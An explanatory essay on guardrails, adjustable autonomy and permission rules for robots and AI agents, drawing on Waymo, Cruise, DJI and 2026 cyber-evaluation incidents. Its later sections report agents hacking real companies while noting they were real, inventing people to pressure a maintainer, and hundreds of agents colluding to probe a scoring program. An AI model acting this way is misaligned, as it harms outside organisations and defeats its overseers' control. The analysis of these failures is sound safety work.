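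When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules instead, some were flawed. One banned all pouring, which prevented watering the houseplant. Another did not cover the danger of heating a kettle filled with wine. A rule for cars required a sudden stop for any obstacle within five metres. Wang and colleagues report that 95.56 per cent of the tasks blocked by the household rules were really risky (precision) and that the rules blocked 70.96 per cent of risky tasks (recall). Elsewhere they describe the 95.56 per cent as the share of risky cases blocked, which would be recall, so it is unclear how many dangers the rules missed.

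*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which starts with general rules such as not harming anyone. A language model uses these rules and the robot's current map to set specific limits, such as not driving to the spot where a person is standing. This model never receives the user's request, so the request cannot influence the limits. A second program then uses formal logic to check the robot's plan against the limits, and if the plan violates them, replaces it with one that complies.

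In simulation, the researchers tested seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including blocking an emergency exit, with ten wordings of each in three environments. They worded some requests to get past the planner's own refusals, and for the most effective of these, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans from 92.3 to 2.3 per cent. When they asked plainly, the planner accepted only 1.3 per cent of the requests without RoboGuard and 0.2 per cent with it. The larger reduction therefore measures protection in the worst case rather than in ordinary use. On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped every unsafe plan.

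The logic guarantees that the final plan obeys the limits, but not that the limits are right. Some failures occurred because the language model did not recognise a danger, for example that a hammer could be used as a weapon. When the model had to produce the limits without reasoning step by step, failures in one set of tests rose from 4.3 to 12.8 per cent. RoboGuard also needs an accurate map. In one test, it set no limit to protect a person until the robot had found her and added her to the map. If the camera had missed her, the logic would have allowed a plan to drive through where she stood.

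### Dangers that develop over several steps

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) points out that RoboGuard filters plans before the robot carries them out, but does not monitor the work or help the robot recover when something goes wrong. Several newer systems try to act during the task. *RoboSafe* (2025) checks both the next action and the recent past. Before a robot turns on a microwave, the software checks for metal inside. If the robot has turned on a stove, the software can require it to turn the stove off within a set number of steps, and adds that action to the plan if the robot has not done so. An outside program can therefore enforce an obligation, which a check that only blocks actions could not do. The paper reports 36.8 per cent fewer hazards than leading alternatives, with nearly unchanged performance on ordinary tasks.

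*ProbGuard* (2025), from the group that made AgentSpec, builds a statistical model of how the robot usually moves from one situation to the next. It intervenes when a violation becomes likely, even if the next action is harmless in itself. Intervening early leaves more time to prevent harm, but it will also interrupt some robots that would not have broken a rule.

Other systems make the rules easier to write or correct. *LabGuard* (2026) turns written laboratory rules into checks, such as one that stops a robot from mixing hydrochloric acid with bleach. *AutoSpec* (2026) refines rules using recorded runs, including 100 from simulated household robots. Just over half of those runs were unsafe, a far higher proportion than should occur in any home, so rules tuned on them might be too strict for everyday use.

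Independent tests give less favourable results than the developers' own. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six guardrails on simulated household tasks and found that none was best on safety, usability and speed together. Harmful requests led to actual harm in about 48 per cent of runs without a guardrail and 24 per cent with RoboGuard, a much smaller improvement than RoboGuard's developers measured. The developers had used different tasks, with a robot that moved through buildings rather than one that handled household objects. Anyone using a guardrail in a new setting should therefore test it there first.

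### The cost of false blocks

A guardrail's safety record means little without the number of harmless actions it stops, because a guardrail that blocked everything would have a perfect record. RoboGuard blocked none of the ten safe tasks in its developers' tests, but a system that wrongly blocked a quarter of all safe tasks would still have about a 6 per cent chance of passing all ten. AgentSpec's test on programs that write and run code had a larger sample. Its rules flagged 333 pieces of code for inspection, and the researchers judged 58 of these, about one in six, to be harmless. All the code came from risky requests, so the proportion might be higher in ordinary work.

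*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites formal monitors that raised an alarm on 29.3 per cent of harmless runs. Suppose a hospital used a monitor with that false-alarm rate for 1,000 robot errands, ten of them dangerous, and it caught nine of the ten. It would also stop about 290 of the 990 harmless errands. About 97 per cent of its alarms would be false, so the staff would soon try to turn it off.

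*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a system that stops unsafe actions does not necessarily make the robot finish the task safely. Suppose a kitchen robot has picked up a pan of hot oil, and the guardrail rejects each surface where it tries to put the pan down. Every rejection may be right, but the robot is still holding hot oil, which is also dangerous. The guardrail should have run its check before the robot lifted the pan, or the rules should have named a safe place to put it.

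### From a limit to advice

A geofence is a boundary on a digital map that limits where a machine may go. The drone maker DJI used one for more than a decade. A DJI drone compared its satellite position with a map of restricted zones, such as those around major airports, and would not take off in a zone or fly into one unless the company had unlocked it. In January 2025, DJI removed this block in the United States. It replaced its own map with data from the Federal Aviation Administration and turned the restricted zones into "enhanced warning zones", where the pilot gets a warning but can fly on.

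DJI argued that it had introduced the geofence voluntarily, when small drones were new and regulators had not yet written rules for them. The FAA does not require manufacturers to block flights and holds the pilot responsible. Most drones in the United States must now broadcast their identity and position, so the authorities have a way to find someone who breaks the rules. DJI also said the old system had delayed people with official permission to fly, including emergency services, because they also needed the company to unlock the drone.

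Brendan Schulman, who had previously led DJI's policy work, objected that the change would matter most for pilots who know little about airspace restrictions. He also said there was substantial evidence that geofencing had made aviation safer. The timing added to the criticism because, four days before the announcement, a small drone had hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles and made a hole in its wing. The collision happened before the change, but it showed the danger of careless flying.

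Flights that were illegal before the change are still illegal, but the United States now relies on sanctioning where DJI had used regimentation. A fine may deter a pilot who knows the rules and expects to be caught, but it does little to stop one who doesn't know there is an airport behind the hill. The warning is meant for that pilot. It may work the first time, but people who often fly near a zone may soon dismiss it without reading it.

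DJI had made the same change in the United Kingdom and several European Union countries a year earlier. Researchers could compare how often DJI drones entered restricted airspace there before and after the change, using countries that still had the block as a control. Until someone publishes such a comparison, it would be better to keep the block in the few places where a drone could bring down an airliner, and to unlock it automatically for anyone with official permission. Automatic unlocking would deal with the delays, which were a fault in how DJI granted exceptions and did not justify removing the limit.

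## Changing permissions while the machine works

An emergency operation may need blood at three in the morning, when the only free carrier is a delivery robot that the hospital bans from the operating-theatre corridor. The night manager could lift the ban for the length of the trip. That would be adjustable autonomy, and Bradshaw and colleagues distinguish four things that someone can adjust:

- Permissions: the manager lets the robot use the theatre corridor until it has delivered the blood.
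- Obligations: she requires it to report its position every ten seconds on this trip, instead of every minute.
- Possibilities: a porter moves a parked bed that was blocking the corridor.
- Capabilities: a technician sends the robot a map of the corridor, which it has never entered.

The first two change the rules, the third changes the situation and the fourth changes the machine. Changes to permissions are easy to forget. Somebody will soon notice that the bed is missing, but a permission the manager granted in a hurry could stay in force unnoticed for months, so she should make it expire at the end of the trip.

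### Who makes the change

The manager knows about the operation, but she may be busy when the call comes. The robot could start the change itself. It can usually give up a permission without asking, for example by staying out of the lifts when its camera is dirty. It shouldn't widen its own permissions, because a robot that may remove any ban it considers unnecessary has no real bans, but it can ask someone else to remove one.

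A separate service can also make the change. *Toward trustworthy adjustable autonomy in KAoS* describes one called Kaa (KAoS Adjustable Autonomy), built by the developers of KAoS. Kaa uses decision theory to compare adjustments. It estimates how good or bad the possible results of each adjustment would be, weights those estimates by probability, and compares the totals. If the manager does not answer, such a service could compare opening the corridor, continuing to call her and waking a porter.

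Because the service runs outside the robot, a fault in the robot's planner cannot loosen the robot's own rules. But false information still can. For example, anyone who can fake a call from the operating theatre can open the corridor. The hospital also has to quantify how bad it is for a delivery to be late and for a robot to be near a sterile area, and it should decide beforehand which rules the service may never change.

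### When an assistant should ask

In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011, first published in 2002), Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe describe software office assistants that had to decide when to ask their users for input. Each member of their research group at the University of Southern California had one, called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user for presentations. Friday often had no information about where its user was or what he intended. It could ask, but questions interrupted him, and his colleagues might be kept waiting in a meeting room until he answered.

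The first version learned from its users. Friday recorded about a dozen facts about each situation and asked what the user wanted done, and whether it could make such decisions alone in future. It used the answers to build two decision trees, one for choosing an action and one for choosing whether to ask. When the second tree told it to ask, Friday waited indefinitely. The researchers then added a limit of five minutes, after which Friday acted alone. That helped, but once the system was running day and night it made some serious mistakes:

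- One Friday cancelled its user's meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from a few examples.
- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- A third delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- A fourth volunteered its user for a presentation he did not want to give, again after a time-out.

After five minutes without a reply, the time-out returned the decision to the program, which had asked because it could not judge the matter well and still had no new information. The repeated delays were a different problem. Each one followed a rule that Friday had learned correctly, but they added up to about four hours, and the rule did not account for the inconvenience to everyone else.

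Scerri and colleagues replaced the single choice between asking and acting with a planned sequence, which they call a transfer-of-control strategy. In their notation, H(5)A means that the human has control for five minutes and then the agent decides. A strategy can also include D, a change to arrangements with other people, such as postponing a meeting to gain time.

To compare strategies, the program needs the quality of each party's decision, the chance of a reply at each moment, the cost of waiting, and the cost and benefit of any D. If the quality of the decisions stays constant, the expected utility of asking for up to T minutes and then acting is

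EU = ∫₀ᵀ p(t) [Q_H − W(t)] dt + [1 − ∫₀ᵀ p(t) dt] [Q_A − W(T)]

Here Q_H and Q_A are the values of the human's and the agent's decisions, p(t) describes how likely a reply is at time t, and W(t) is the penalty for waiting until then. The first term covers replies that arrive in time, and the second covers the case where no reply arrives in time.

The group used the new system for more than six months. According to Scerri and colleagues, it consistently made sensible choices, often transferring control several times when a user didn't respond. Users still wanted some guarantees, so the researchers added constraints that could forbid Friday from taking a particular action or force it to ask.

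Oddly, the program in their experiments also acted alone more often when changing the arrangements caused either very little or a great deal of disruption, and less often in between. A plausible explanation is that giving the user more time is too disruptive when delays cause serious problems, whereas the program can use a minor delay to postpone the decision until it has better information itself.

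### Ten minutes of silence

A hypothetical case with simple numbers shows what asking is worth. Suppose a decision by the machine alone is worth −2, a decision by its owner is worth 8.5, and each minute of waiting costs 1. If the machine waits until she answers, asking is worth 8.5 minus the expected wait, so it beats acting alone when

8.5 − expected wait > −2

That is true for any expected wait under 10.5 minutes. Under Bradshaw's simpler rule, a robot vacuum cleaner may proceed if it has asked and received no reply for ten minutes. The two figures are close, but the 10.5 minutes is a wait predicted before asking, while the ten minutes is time already spent waiting. The vacuum cleaner can't recover that time, so it should keep waiting if the *further* wait is likely to be short.

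A time-out makes sense when silence suggests that nobody is there to reply. If a reply is equally likely in every minute, however long the machine has waited, the expected remaining wait stays the same. The machine should then either act at once or wait for as long as it takes, and no time-out is better than both.

Suppose the owner is at home 80 per cent of the time and then answers after three minutes on average, again with a constant chance of a reply. The rest of the time she is out and never answers. With a time-out of T minutes, the expected value is

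4 − 6e^(−T/3) − 0.2T

| Time-out | Expected value |
|---|---|
| 0 minutes (never ask) | −2.0 |
| 5 minutes | 1.9 |
| 7 minutes | 2.0 |
| 10 minutes | 1.8 |
| 30 minutes | −2.0 |

The best time-out is just under seven minutes, and ten is nearly as good. Waiting half an hour is as bad as never asking. Bradshaw's rule would therefore work well for this owner. However, these figures are invented, and an owner who answers more slowly would need a longer time-out.

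The rule depends much more on what the machine does when the time runs out. If a wrong decision could flood the kitchen, acting alone might be worth −200, and silence should never count as permission. The vacuum cleaner could also give up and leave the floor dirty. If that is worth 0, it is better than acting alone at −2, and the machine should return to its dock when nobody answers.

Changing the arrangements can be better still. If the same values apply before a meeting, but Friday's user is expected to take 12 minutes to reply, asking is worth −3.5, which is worse than acting alone. If Friday could postpone the meeting by 15 minutes for a one-time penalty of 3, and the reply was sure to come within that time, asking would be worth 5.5.

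People may also object less than designers expect when a robot acts without approval. *Dynamic Robot Autonomy* starts with the case of a robot that has worked out how to rescue a failing mission but cannot reach its team leader for approval. People in the study accepted a robot that acted on its own for the good of the team. They saw it more as a team member and found it easier to work with, and there was some evidence that it reduced their mental load.

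### What people do with approval requests

The value of 8.5 assumes that the owner thinks about the question before she answers. Many programming agents ask for approval before they change a file or run a command, so there is a lot of data on whether people think before they answer. When Anthropic introduced an automatic mode for its agent Claude Code in March 2026, it reported that users approved 93 per cent of these requests.

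That figure alone doesn't show that people approve requests without reading them. If ten of 1,000 requests were harmful, a careful user might refuse all ten and another 60 that she didn't want, for an approval rate of 93 per cent. A careless user who refused 70 at random would have the same rate but would stop fewer than one of the harmful requests on average. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to insert requests they know to be harmful and count the refusals.

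Many people stop answering approval requests altogether. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that the share rose to over 40 per cent among users with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They may have been moving from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something went wrong. That is a reasonable way to supervise file edits, which are easy to undo, but it would be a bad way to supervise payments.

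The automatic mode gives routine decisions to a second model, which checks actions and blocks those that seem to go beyond what the user wanted. In Anthropic's tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions and missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. Whether that is better than a person depends on how many of those cases tired users would have caught, which can't be worked out from the approval rate. Anthropic also sells the product, and its figures concern programmers rather than people in charge of robots.

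Independent research on other kinds of warning gives some reason for concern. *Android Permissions* (Felt and colleagues, 2012) found that only 17 per cent of participants paid attention to permissions when installing an app. A review by van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) found that hospital clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts, though often with good reason, since many of the alerts were irrelevant to the patient. Vance and colleagues (2018) tracked people's responses to warnings on their phones for three weeks. People heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was much smaller when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

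But habituation is not inevitable. Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* (2013) examined millions of browser warnings and found that people clicked through about 70 per cent of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only a third of Firefox's. In either browser, they clicked through at most a quarter of the malware and phishing warnings. A warning's design, the danger it describes and how often it is a false alarm all seem to matter.

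A hospital could apply this by letting its robot make routine choices and ask only about actions that are hard to undo. The request should describe the consequence, such as "Drive past the open door of theatre 2?", so that a nurse can judge it. If the robot asks "Enter zone 7?", a nurse who doesn't know where that is may quickly say yes.

### Too many cars asking at once

Even careful people can answer only a limited number of questions. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and darkened traffic lights across much of the city. Many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road, some at junctions. The company suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

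Three days after the outage, Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark lights that Saturday. They sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. It said it would now give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

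The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the rides, said it was looking into the incident. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for the cars, talked with Waymo and city officials. Waymo's account is believable because the company admits that its own procedure contributed, but the account omits the number of requests and the length of the delays, so outsiders cannot use it to check how well the procedure worked.

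Some invented figures illustrate how such a backlog grows. Suppose 20 people each answer a request in 30 seconds, which gives a capacity of 40 requests a minute. On a normal day the cars send ten a minute, and the staff have plenty of time to spare. During a power cut, the cars send 100:

- The backlog grows by 100 − 40 = 60 requests a minute.
- After ten minutes, 600 requests are waiting.
- A car that asks at that point waits 600 ÷ 40 = 15 minutes.
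- If the rate then returns to ten a minute, the staff need 600 ÷ 30 = 20 minutes to clear the backlog.

A real backlog would grow more slowly, because a waiting car does not reach the next dark traffic light and send another request. But the stopped cars also block other traffic, including any staff coming to move them.

Each car's request could be sensible if its software assumed the usual short wait. With the values from the vacuum cleaner's case, asking stops being worthwhile when the expected wait reaches 10.5 minutes, which would happen here within about seven minutes. A machine that asks for help therefore needs an up-to-date estimate of the wait. Answering 100 requests a minute would take a staff of 50, most of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. If the cars could safely decide 70 per cent of the cases themselves, the original 20 people could handle the remaining 30 requests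 a minute.

### Permissions that follow the evidence

Waymo changed its procedure after the outage. A system could also change permissions automatically, as soon as the reasons for granting them no longer hold. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes this for software agents, though the idea also applies to robots.

Suppose a hospital lets its robot drive at 1.5 metres per second because tests on dry floors showed that it could stop in time. When a cleaner mops the corridor, the test report is still accurate, but it no longer applies to the floor the robot is on. Shajari distinguishes validity from applicability, and evidence counts only if it has both. On the wet floor, the tests no longer support the claim that the robot can stop in time, so the system could lower the speed limit until the floor is dry, without any change to the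 robot or the hospital's policy.

The system can also widen permissions when the evidence returns or new tests support more freedom, but never beyond a ceiling set by the person or organisation the agent works for. If the hospital's ceiling is 2 metres per second, the robot may not drive at 3, however many tests it passes. Some changes neither widen nor narrow permissions overall. For example, the robot might lose permission to use the lifts but gain permission to work at night.

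An agent's permissions may also change after it gets approval for an action but before the action happens. In Shajari's example, a trading agent gets approval for an order, which then waits in a queue. Before a program submits the order, new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit. The system numbers each version of the agent's authority, and this change raises the number from 41 to 42. The enforcement point just before the broker rejects the order because it carries number 41. To trade, the agent needs a new approval under version 42. A hospital could use the same method to stop a robot from acting at noon on a permission that the manager withdrew at eleven.

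This matters more for agents that learn while they work. An agent that rewrites its own instructions or acquires new skills keeps the same name and password, so an ordinary access check would treat it as unchanged. In Shajari's design, the system re-examines a permission when an update could affect the reasons for it.

Shajari tested the design in one field, trading, using scripted scenarios and a simulated broker. The software denied actions by default, narrowed and restored permissions as evidence changed, left them alone when a change was irrelevant, and rejected outdated orders. These tests show that the program follows its specification in those scenarios, but not that it would have prevented losses in a real market. Shajari doesn't claim that the program can prevent harm in general.

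Listing the dependencies is probably the hardest part. The system reviews the speed limit on a wet floor only if somebody has recorded that the braking tests assumed a dry floor and has installed a way to detect water. If the tests also assumed an empty drawer and nobody wrote that down, the robot will drive at full speed with 40 kilograms of linen. Permissions could also change too often. A moisture reading near the threshold might switch the limit every few seconds, so the hospital would want to require that the floor stay dry for a while before the robot speeds up.

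### Whether autonomy is the right thing to adjust

Some of the researchers who developed adjustable autonomy later concluded that it focuses on the wrong question. *Coactive Design*, by Johnson, Bradshaw, Feltovich and colleagues, calls it an "autonomy-centered" approach because it concentrates on who does a task and how independently. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, places adjustable autonomy in a long line of proposals for making machines more like teammates, alongside function allocation and supervisory control.

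Their objection rests on the mutual dependence in joint work. The paper on coactive design illustrates this with an example from Clark, in which a pianist may play the same notes in a duet as in a solo, but in the duet she also has to listen, wait and give cues. Handing the machine more or fewer tasks does not provide those cues.

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, tested this with a computer game called Blocks World for Teams. A person and a software agent each moved a figure through nine rooms to find coloured blocks and deliver them in a given order. They could not see each other, and each could see only the blocks in the room they were in. The agent never made a mistake in the tasks it received. Twenty-four students at Delft University of Technology each played under four conditions:

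1. The person directed every step, such as going to a room or picking up a block.
2. The person gave somewhat larger commands, such as going to a room and entering it.
3. The person told the agent to find or deliver a colour, and the agent chose where to search.
4. The person told the agent to achieve the goal, and it did everything else, including choosing the colour.

The agent reported when it had completed a task but not what it had seen or was about to do. Johnson and colleagues left these reports out on purpose. They expected more autonomy to reduce the work of managing the agent but make the agent harder to follow, so the team would eventually do worse.

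The participants found the agent less demanding as its autonomy increased, but they also found it harder to tell what it was doing or would do next. Both trends were statistically significant. Fifteen of the 24 thought the team performed best in the third condition, and only four chose the fourth. In the fourth condition, the agent blocked the person's way into rooms far more often, and the two players sometimes carried blocks of the same colour when they needed only one.

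The effect on the team's speed is much less certain. Average completion times improved up to the third condition and worsened in the fourth, as the researchers had predicted, but the differences were not significant (p = 0.20). A typical mistake added about 30 seconds, while times varied by about 160 seconds from one run to the next. Johnson and colleagues point out that 83 per cent of the 24 participants were fastest in a condition other than the fourth. If the four conditions did not differ in speed, one would expect 75 per cent, which is two people fewer.

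Players dropped or misplaced only ten blocks in the whole experiment, five of them in the fourth condition, so these errors are weak evidence too. The experiment shows that an agent can come to require less work from people while becoming harder to follow, and that people may prefer an agent with less autonomy, but it doesn't establish that the teams became slower.

The fully autonomous agent also didn't announce what it was doing. A fifth condition, in which it said "I am fetching the red block", would have shown how much of the trouble came from its autonomy and how much from the missing message. If the message had solved most of the trouble, the agent could have kept its full autonomy.

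### Designing for interdependence

Coactive design, the alternative proposed by Johnson and colleagues, starts from the points where one party's work depends on the other's. It requires a machine in joint work to be aware that others depend on it, take this into account when it acts, and be able to give and receive help. Team members need not be equally capable, but their abilities have to fit together.

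For the blood delivery, a designer would therefore consider more than whether the robot may enter the theatre corridor. If the robot cannot see past a patient's bed, for example, it might ask the theatre nurse what is behind the bed and then continue on its own, with no change in who is in charge.

Researchers at the Florida institute used the method to prepare for the 2013 Virtual Robotics Challenge, a contest with simulated disaster robots, and beat 25 other teams. The win shows that the method is practical under pressure, but not how much it contributed, because the teams also differed in programmers, software and experience.

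Some researchers still make a good case for levels of automation. Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher, argued in *Level of Automation Forms a Key Aspect of Autonomy Design* (2018) that designers have to decide how much of each function to automate, and that this decision affects people's workload and their awareness of the situation. In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments and found that more automation generally improved people's routine performance and reduced their workload, but worsened their performance when the automation failed. A scale that predicts this trade-off is useful, even if it leaves out much of what happens within a team. The trade-off could not appear in Blocks World for Teams because its agent never failed.

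The objection is strongest against a single level for the whole machine. Miller's scheme avoids this by setting a separate level for each part of a task, and several of his levels require the machine to report or seek approval. A designer could use such levels to decide which choices the robot makes, and then use coactive design to work out what the people around it need to know at each one. For example, when the night manager opens the theatre corridor, the software could notify the theatre nurse at the same moment, since she may otherwise not learn of the change until a robot appears.

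## Where rules fail

The crews over Überlingen had two authorities to obey, a chain of delegation can lose a condition on the way, and Waymo's staff had more requests than they could answer. In all of these cases the rule itself may have been sound. But rules can also fail in ways of their own:

- No rule covers the case, or the one that does gives a foolish answer.
- The machine misreads the case and so applies the wrong rule.
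- Somebody sets up the boundary wrongly, and the limit in force differs from the one people have in mind.
- The machine pursues its task past a limit that people gave it.

These failures need different repairs, because rewording a rule does not help when a car has misinterpreted a crash, nor do better sensors help when a program has detected a limit and continued past it. Real incidents often involve more than one kind of failure.

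### Exceptions that need exceptions

Most rules have exceptions that nobody writes down. It is acceptable to break the speed limit while driving an accident victim to hospital, for example, and a sensible police officer will see that. Feltovich and colleagues call the difficulty of writing out such exceptions the bureaucrat's dilemma. Every exception contains some word that needs interpreting. The rule's author can leave the interpretation to somebody's judgement or add a definition, but the definition will also contain words that need interpreting.

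The American rule that Congress shall make no law abridging freedom of speech shows how a rule can fail. Few people want it to protect someone who falsely shouts "Fire!" in a crowded theatre. The rule could be restricted to benign speech, but then somebody has to decide what is benign. A very simple machine could apply a rule that protects any speech lasting less than half an hour, but that rule would protect the false alarm and leave out a long lecture.

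A hospital could get into the same difficulty with a rule that its delivery robot must not stop in a doorway:

1. A patient steps in front of the robot as it crosses a threshold. It has to stop, so the hospital adds "unless someone is in its way".
2. The robot cannot judge who is in its way, so a programmer defines this as anyone within a metre of its front. Two nurses then stand talking by the door, and the robot blocks it for ten minutes.
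3. The hospital limits the exception to 20 seconds. A patient with a walking frame needs 30 seconds to get past. After 20, the rule requires the robot to clear the doorway, and because there is a bed behind it, the only way out is towards the patient.

Each change was reasonable and made the rule more exact. Yet a rule meant to help people get through doors now sends the robot towards the slowest walker in the building. A fourth change could exempt people with walking frames, but it would not cover someone on crutches.

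Exact rules make compliance easy to check. Feltovich and colleagues mention American workplace rules that required every handrail to be 28 inches high, however tall the people using it. That height is unsuitable for a basketball player, but a builder and an inspector with a tape measure will always agree on whether a rail complies. The robot's log will likewise show whether it stood in the doorway for 21 seconds.

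The hospital could instead have stopped after the first round and let the robot judge what counted as "in its way". In 2007, Feltovich and colleagues considered this a daunting challenge for software because its perception and reasoning were limited. Language models can now make a fair attempt at it. But a machine allowed to judge when an exception applies can judge wrongly. In 2026, several AI agents mistakenly decided that real companies were part of an exercise.

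### A car that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi, which belonged to the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, hit her at 18.6 miles an hour, according to Smart Cities Dive. It stopped, then started moving again, dragging her 20 feet underneath it, according to Luu's notes on a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. She survived with serious injuries.

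Cruise had commissioned that report, along with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* summarises Exponent's findings. Before the first collision, the taxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car. It then misclassified its own collision with her as a side impact, so it pulled over to the outermost lane when it should have made an emergency stop. Carrier Management (2024) attributes this to software errors about where the woman was, which part of the taxi had hit her and where the taxi was.

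The taxi was in effect required to pull over under a stated condition. The software registered that condition as true, and the taxi was able to pull over. Comparing the rules with one another would have revealed nothing wrong. An outside check that relied on the same description of the crash would also have let the taxi move. To prevent this, the check would have needed its own evidence, for example from a sensor under the car.

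A rule for doubtful cases would have been more useful than more exact rules, which would not have solved the problem. The software already distinguished between kinds of collision, and each further distinction gives a car another chance to misclassify one. If dragging a person is ten thousand times as bad as blocking a lane until help arrives, pulling over is better only when the chance that someone is under the car is less than one in ten thousand. This taxi had been tracking a pedestrian moments before the impact, so it could hardly have been that certain that no one was under it.

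California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise acknowledges that one reason was its failure to disclose, at a meeting the morning after the crash, that the taxi had dragged the woman. The chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and later laid off 24 per cent of its employees, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

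Cruise hired both firms, so their reports warrant some caution. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include Cruise and GM, and that its report barely covers Cruise's interactions with GM. That is reason to doubt that its account of Cruise's conduct is complete. These ties matter less for the technical findings, most of which are unfavorable to Cruise.

### Boundaries that were not there

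AI companies test whether their models can break into computer systems, so that they know which safeguards a model needs before release. In a typical test, the model has to find a secret piece of data, called a flag, on a simulated network. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that agents in such tests had reached real systems.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations in six of them, across three incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompt told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, which supplied the test environment, had left the machines online. The prompt also set no limit on where the models could look for the flag.

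"You have no internet access" describes what a machine can do but forbids nothing, and Anthropic used it where it needed a prohibition. When the statement turned out to be false, the prompt had no rule to keep the models away from other people's systems. The false statement also gave the models a reason to treat any company they found as part of the exercise.

The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 took a company's credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs, it wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Before publishing it, the model had written in its reasoning that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that the internet was simulated. An unreleased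 model broke into one company's application but stopped when it concluded that the company was real and unconnected with the exercise.

Anthropic suspended its cyber tests the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It promised broader monitoring and stricter checks on suppliers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, adds that the company has begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

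AISI had given its agents internet access so that they could download tools, but it intended them to attack only a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* acknowledges that nobody had told them not to use the connection against outsiders or not to deceive people. AISI had not thought such instructions clearly necessary for models whose training was supposed to make them act as people intend, and had relied on an unwritten rule, as people do with one another.

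Agents took 19 actions outside the intended scope, across 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. No agent breached or tried to breach the barrier around the institute's own systems. AISI is adding finer controls on internet access, monitoring that can block an action during a run, and checks that each task can be solved within its scope.

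### Past a limit the agents recognised

OpenAI had enforced its limits with technical barriers, disabling internet access and communication between agents in many of its test environments. In July 2026, agents working on a hacking test called ExploitGym got past both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to an unreleased research model.

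The KAoS developers' claim that policies do not need a component's cooperation holds only while the component cannot get around the enforcement point. At OpenAI, hundreds of agents were working together to get around theirs. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

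The agents were trying to pass the test, but many had tasks that were impossible to solve as set. They soon found a way to get the right answers by cheating. They believed that the scoring program would also check how they got their answers, so they looked for ways to deceive it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked, whereas OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. The version of the program that OpenAI used did not check how answers were obtained, so the agents gained nothing by attacking.

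Transcripts that investigators published in August show that some agents described the attack in their reasoning as outside their task and probably unauthorised, but joined anyway. Early accounts had suggested that the agents did not understand what they were doing, and a Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. Other agents in the transcripts refused to take part. One hesitated to cause unauthorised harm, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline. The second agent had no authority to give permission, and the robots on the pier would have ignored such an order because it came from outside the chain of command.

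Schneier (2026) calls this kind of conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*. The comparison fits an agent that takes its instructions too literally, as a genie does with a wish, but it fits less well when the agent's reasoning shows that it recognised what the testers wanted.

The three organisations had set their limits in different ways:

| Organisation | Limit intended | Did the instructions state it? | Did technology enforce it? |
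|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Stay inside a simulation | Only as a false statement that there was no internet access | No, by mistake |
| AISI | Attack only the simulated network | No | No, by choice |
| OpenAI | No internet access and no contact between separate agents | In part: the task named a target, which was not Hugging Face | Yes, but agents found weaknesses |

OpenAI has since strengthened the isolation of its test systems. It now requires software to monitor the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also training models to report a broken task or stop safely.

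### What the October experiments added

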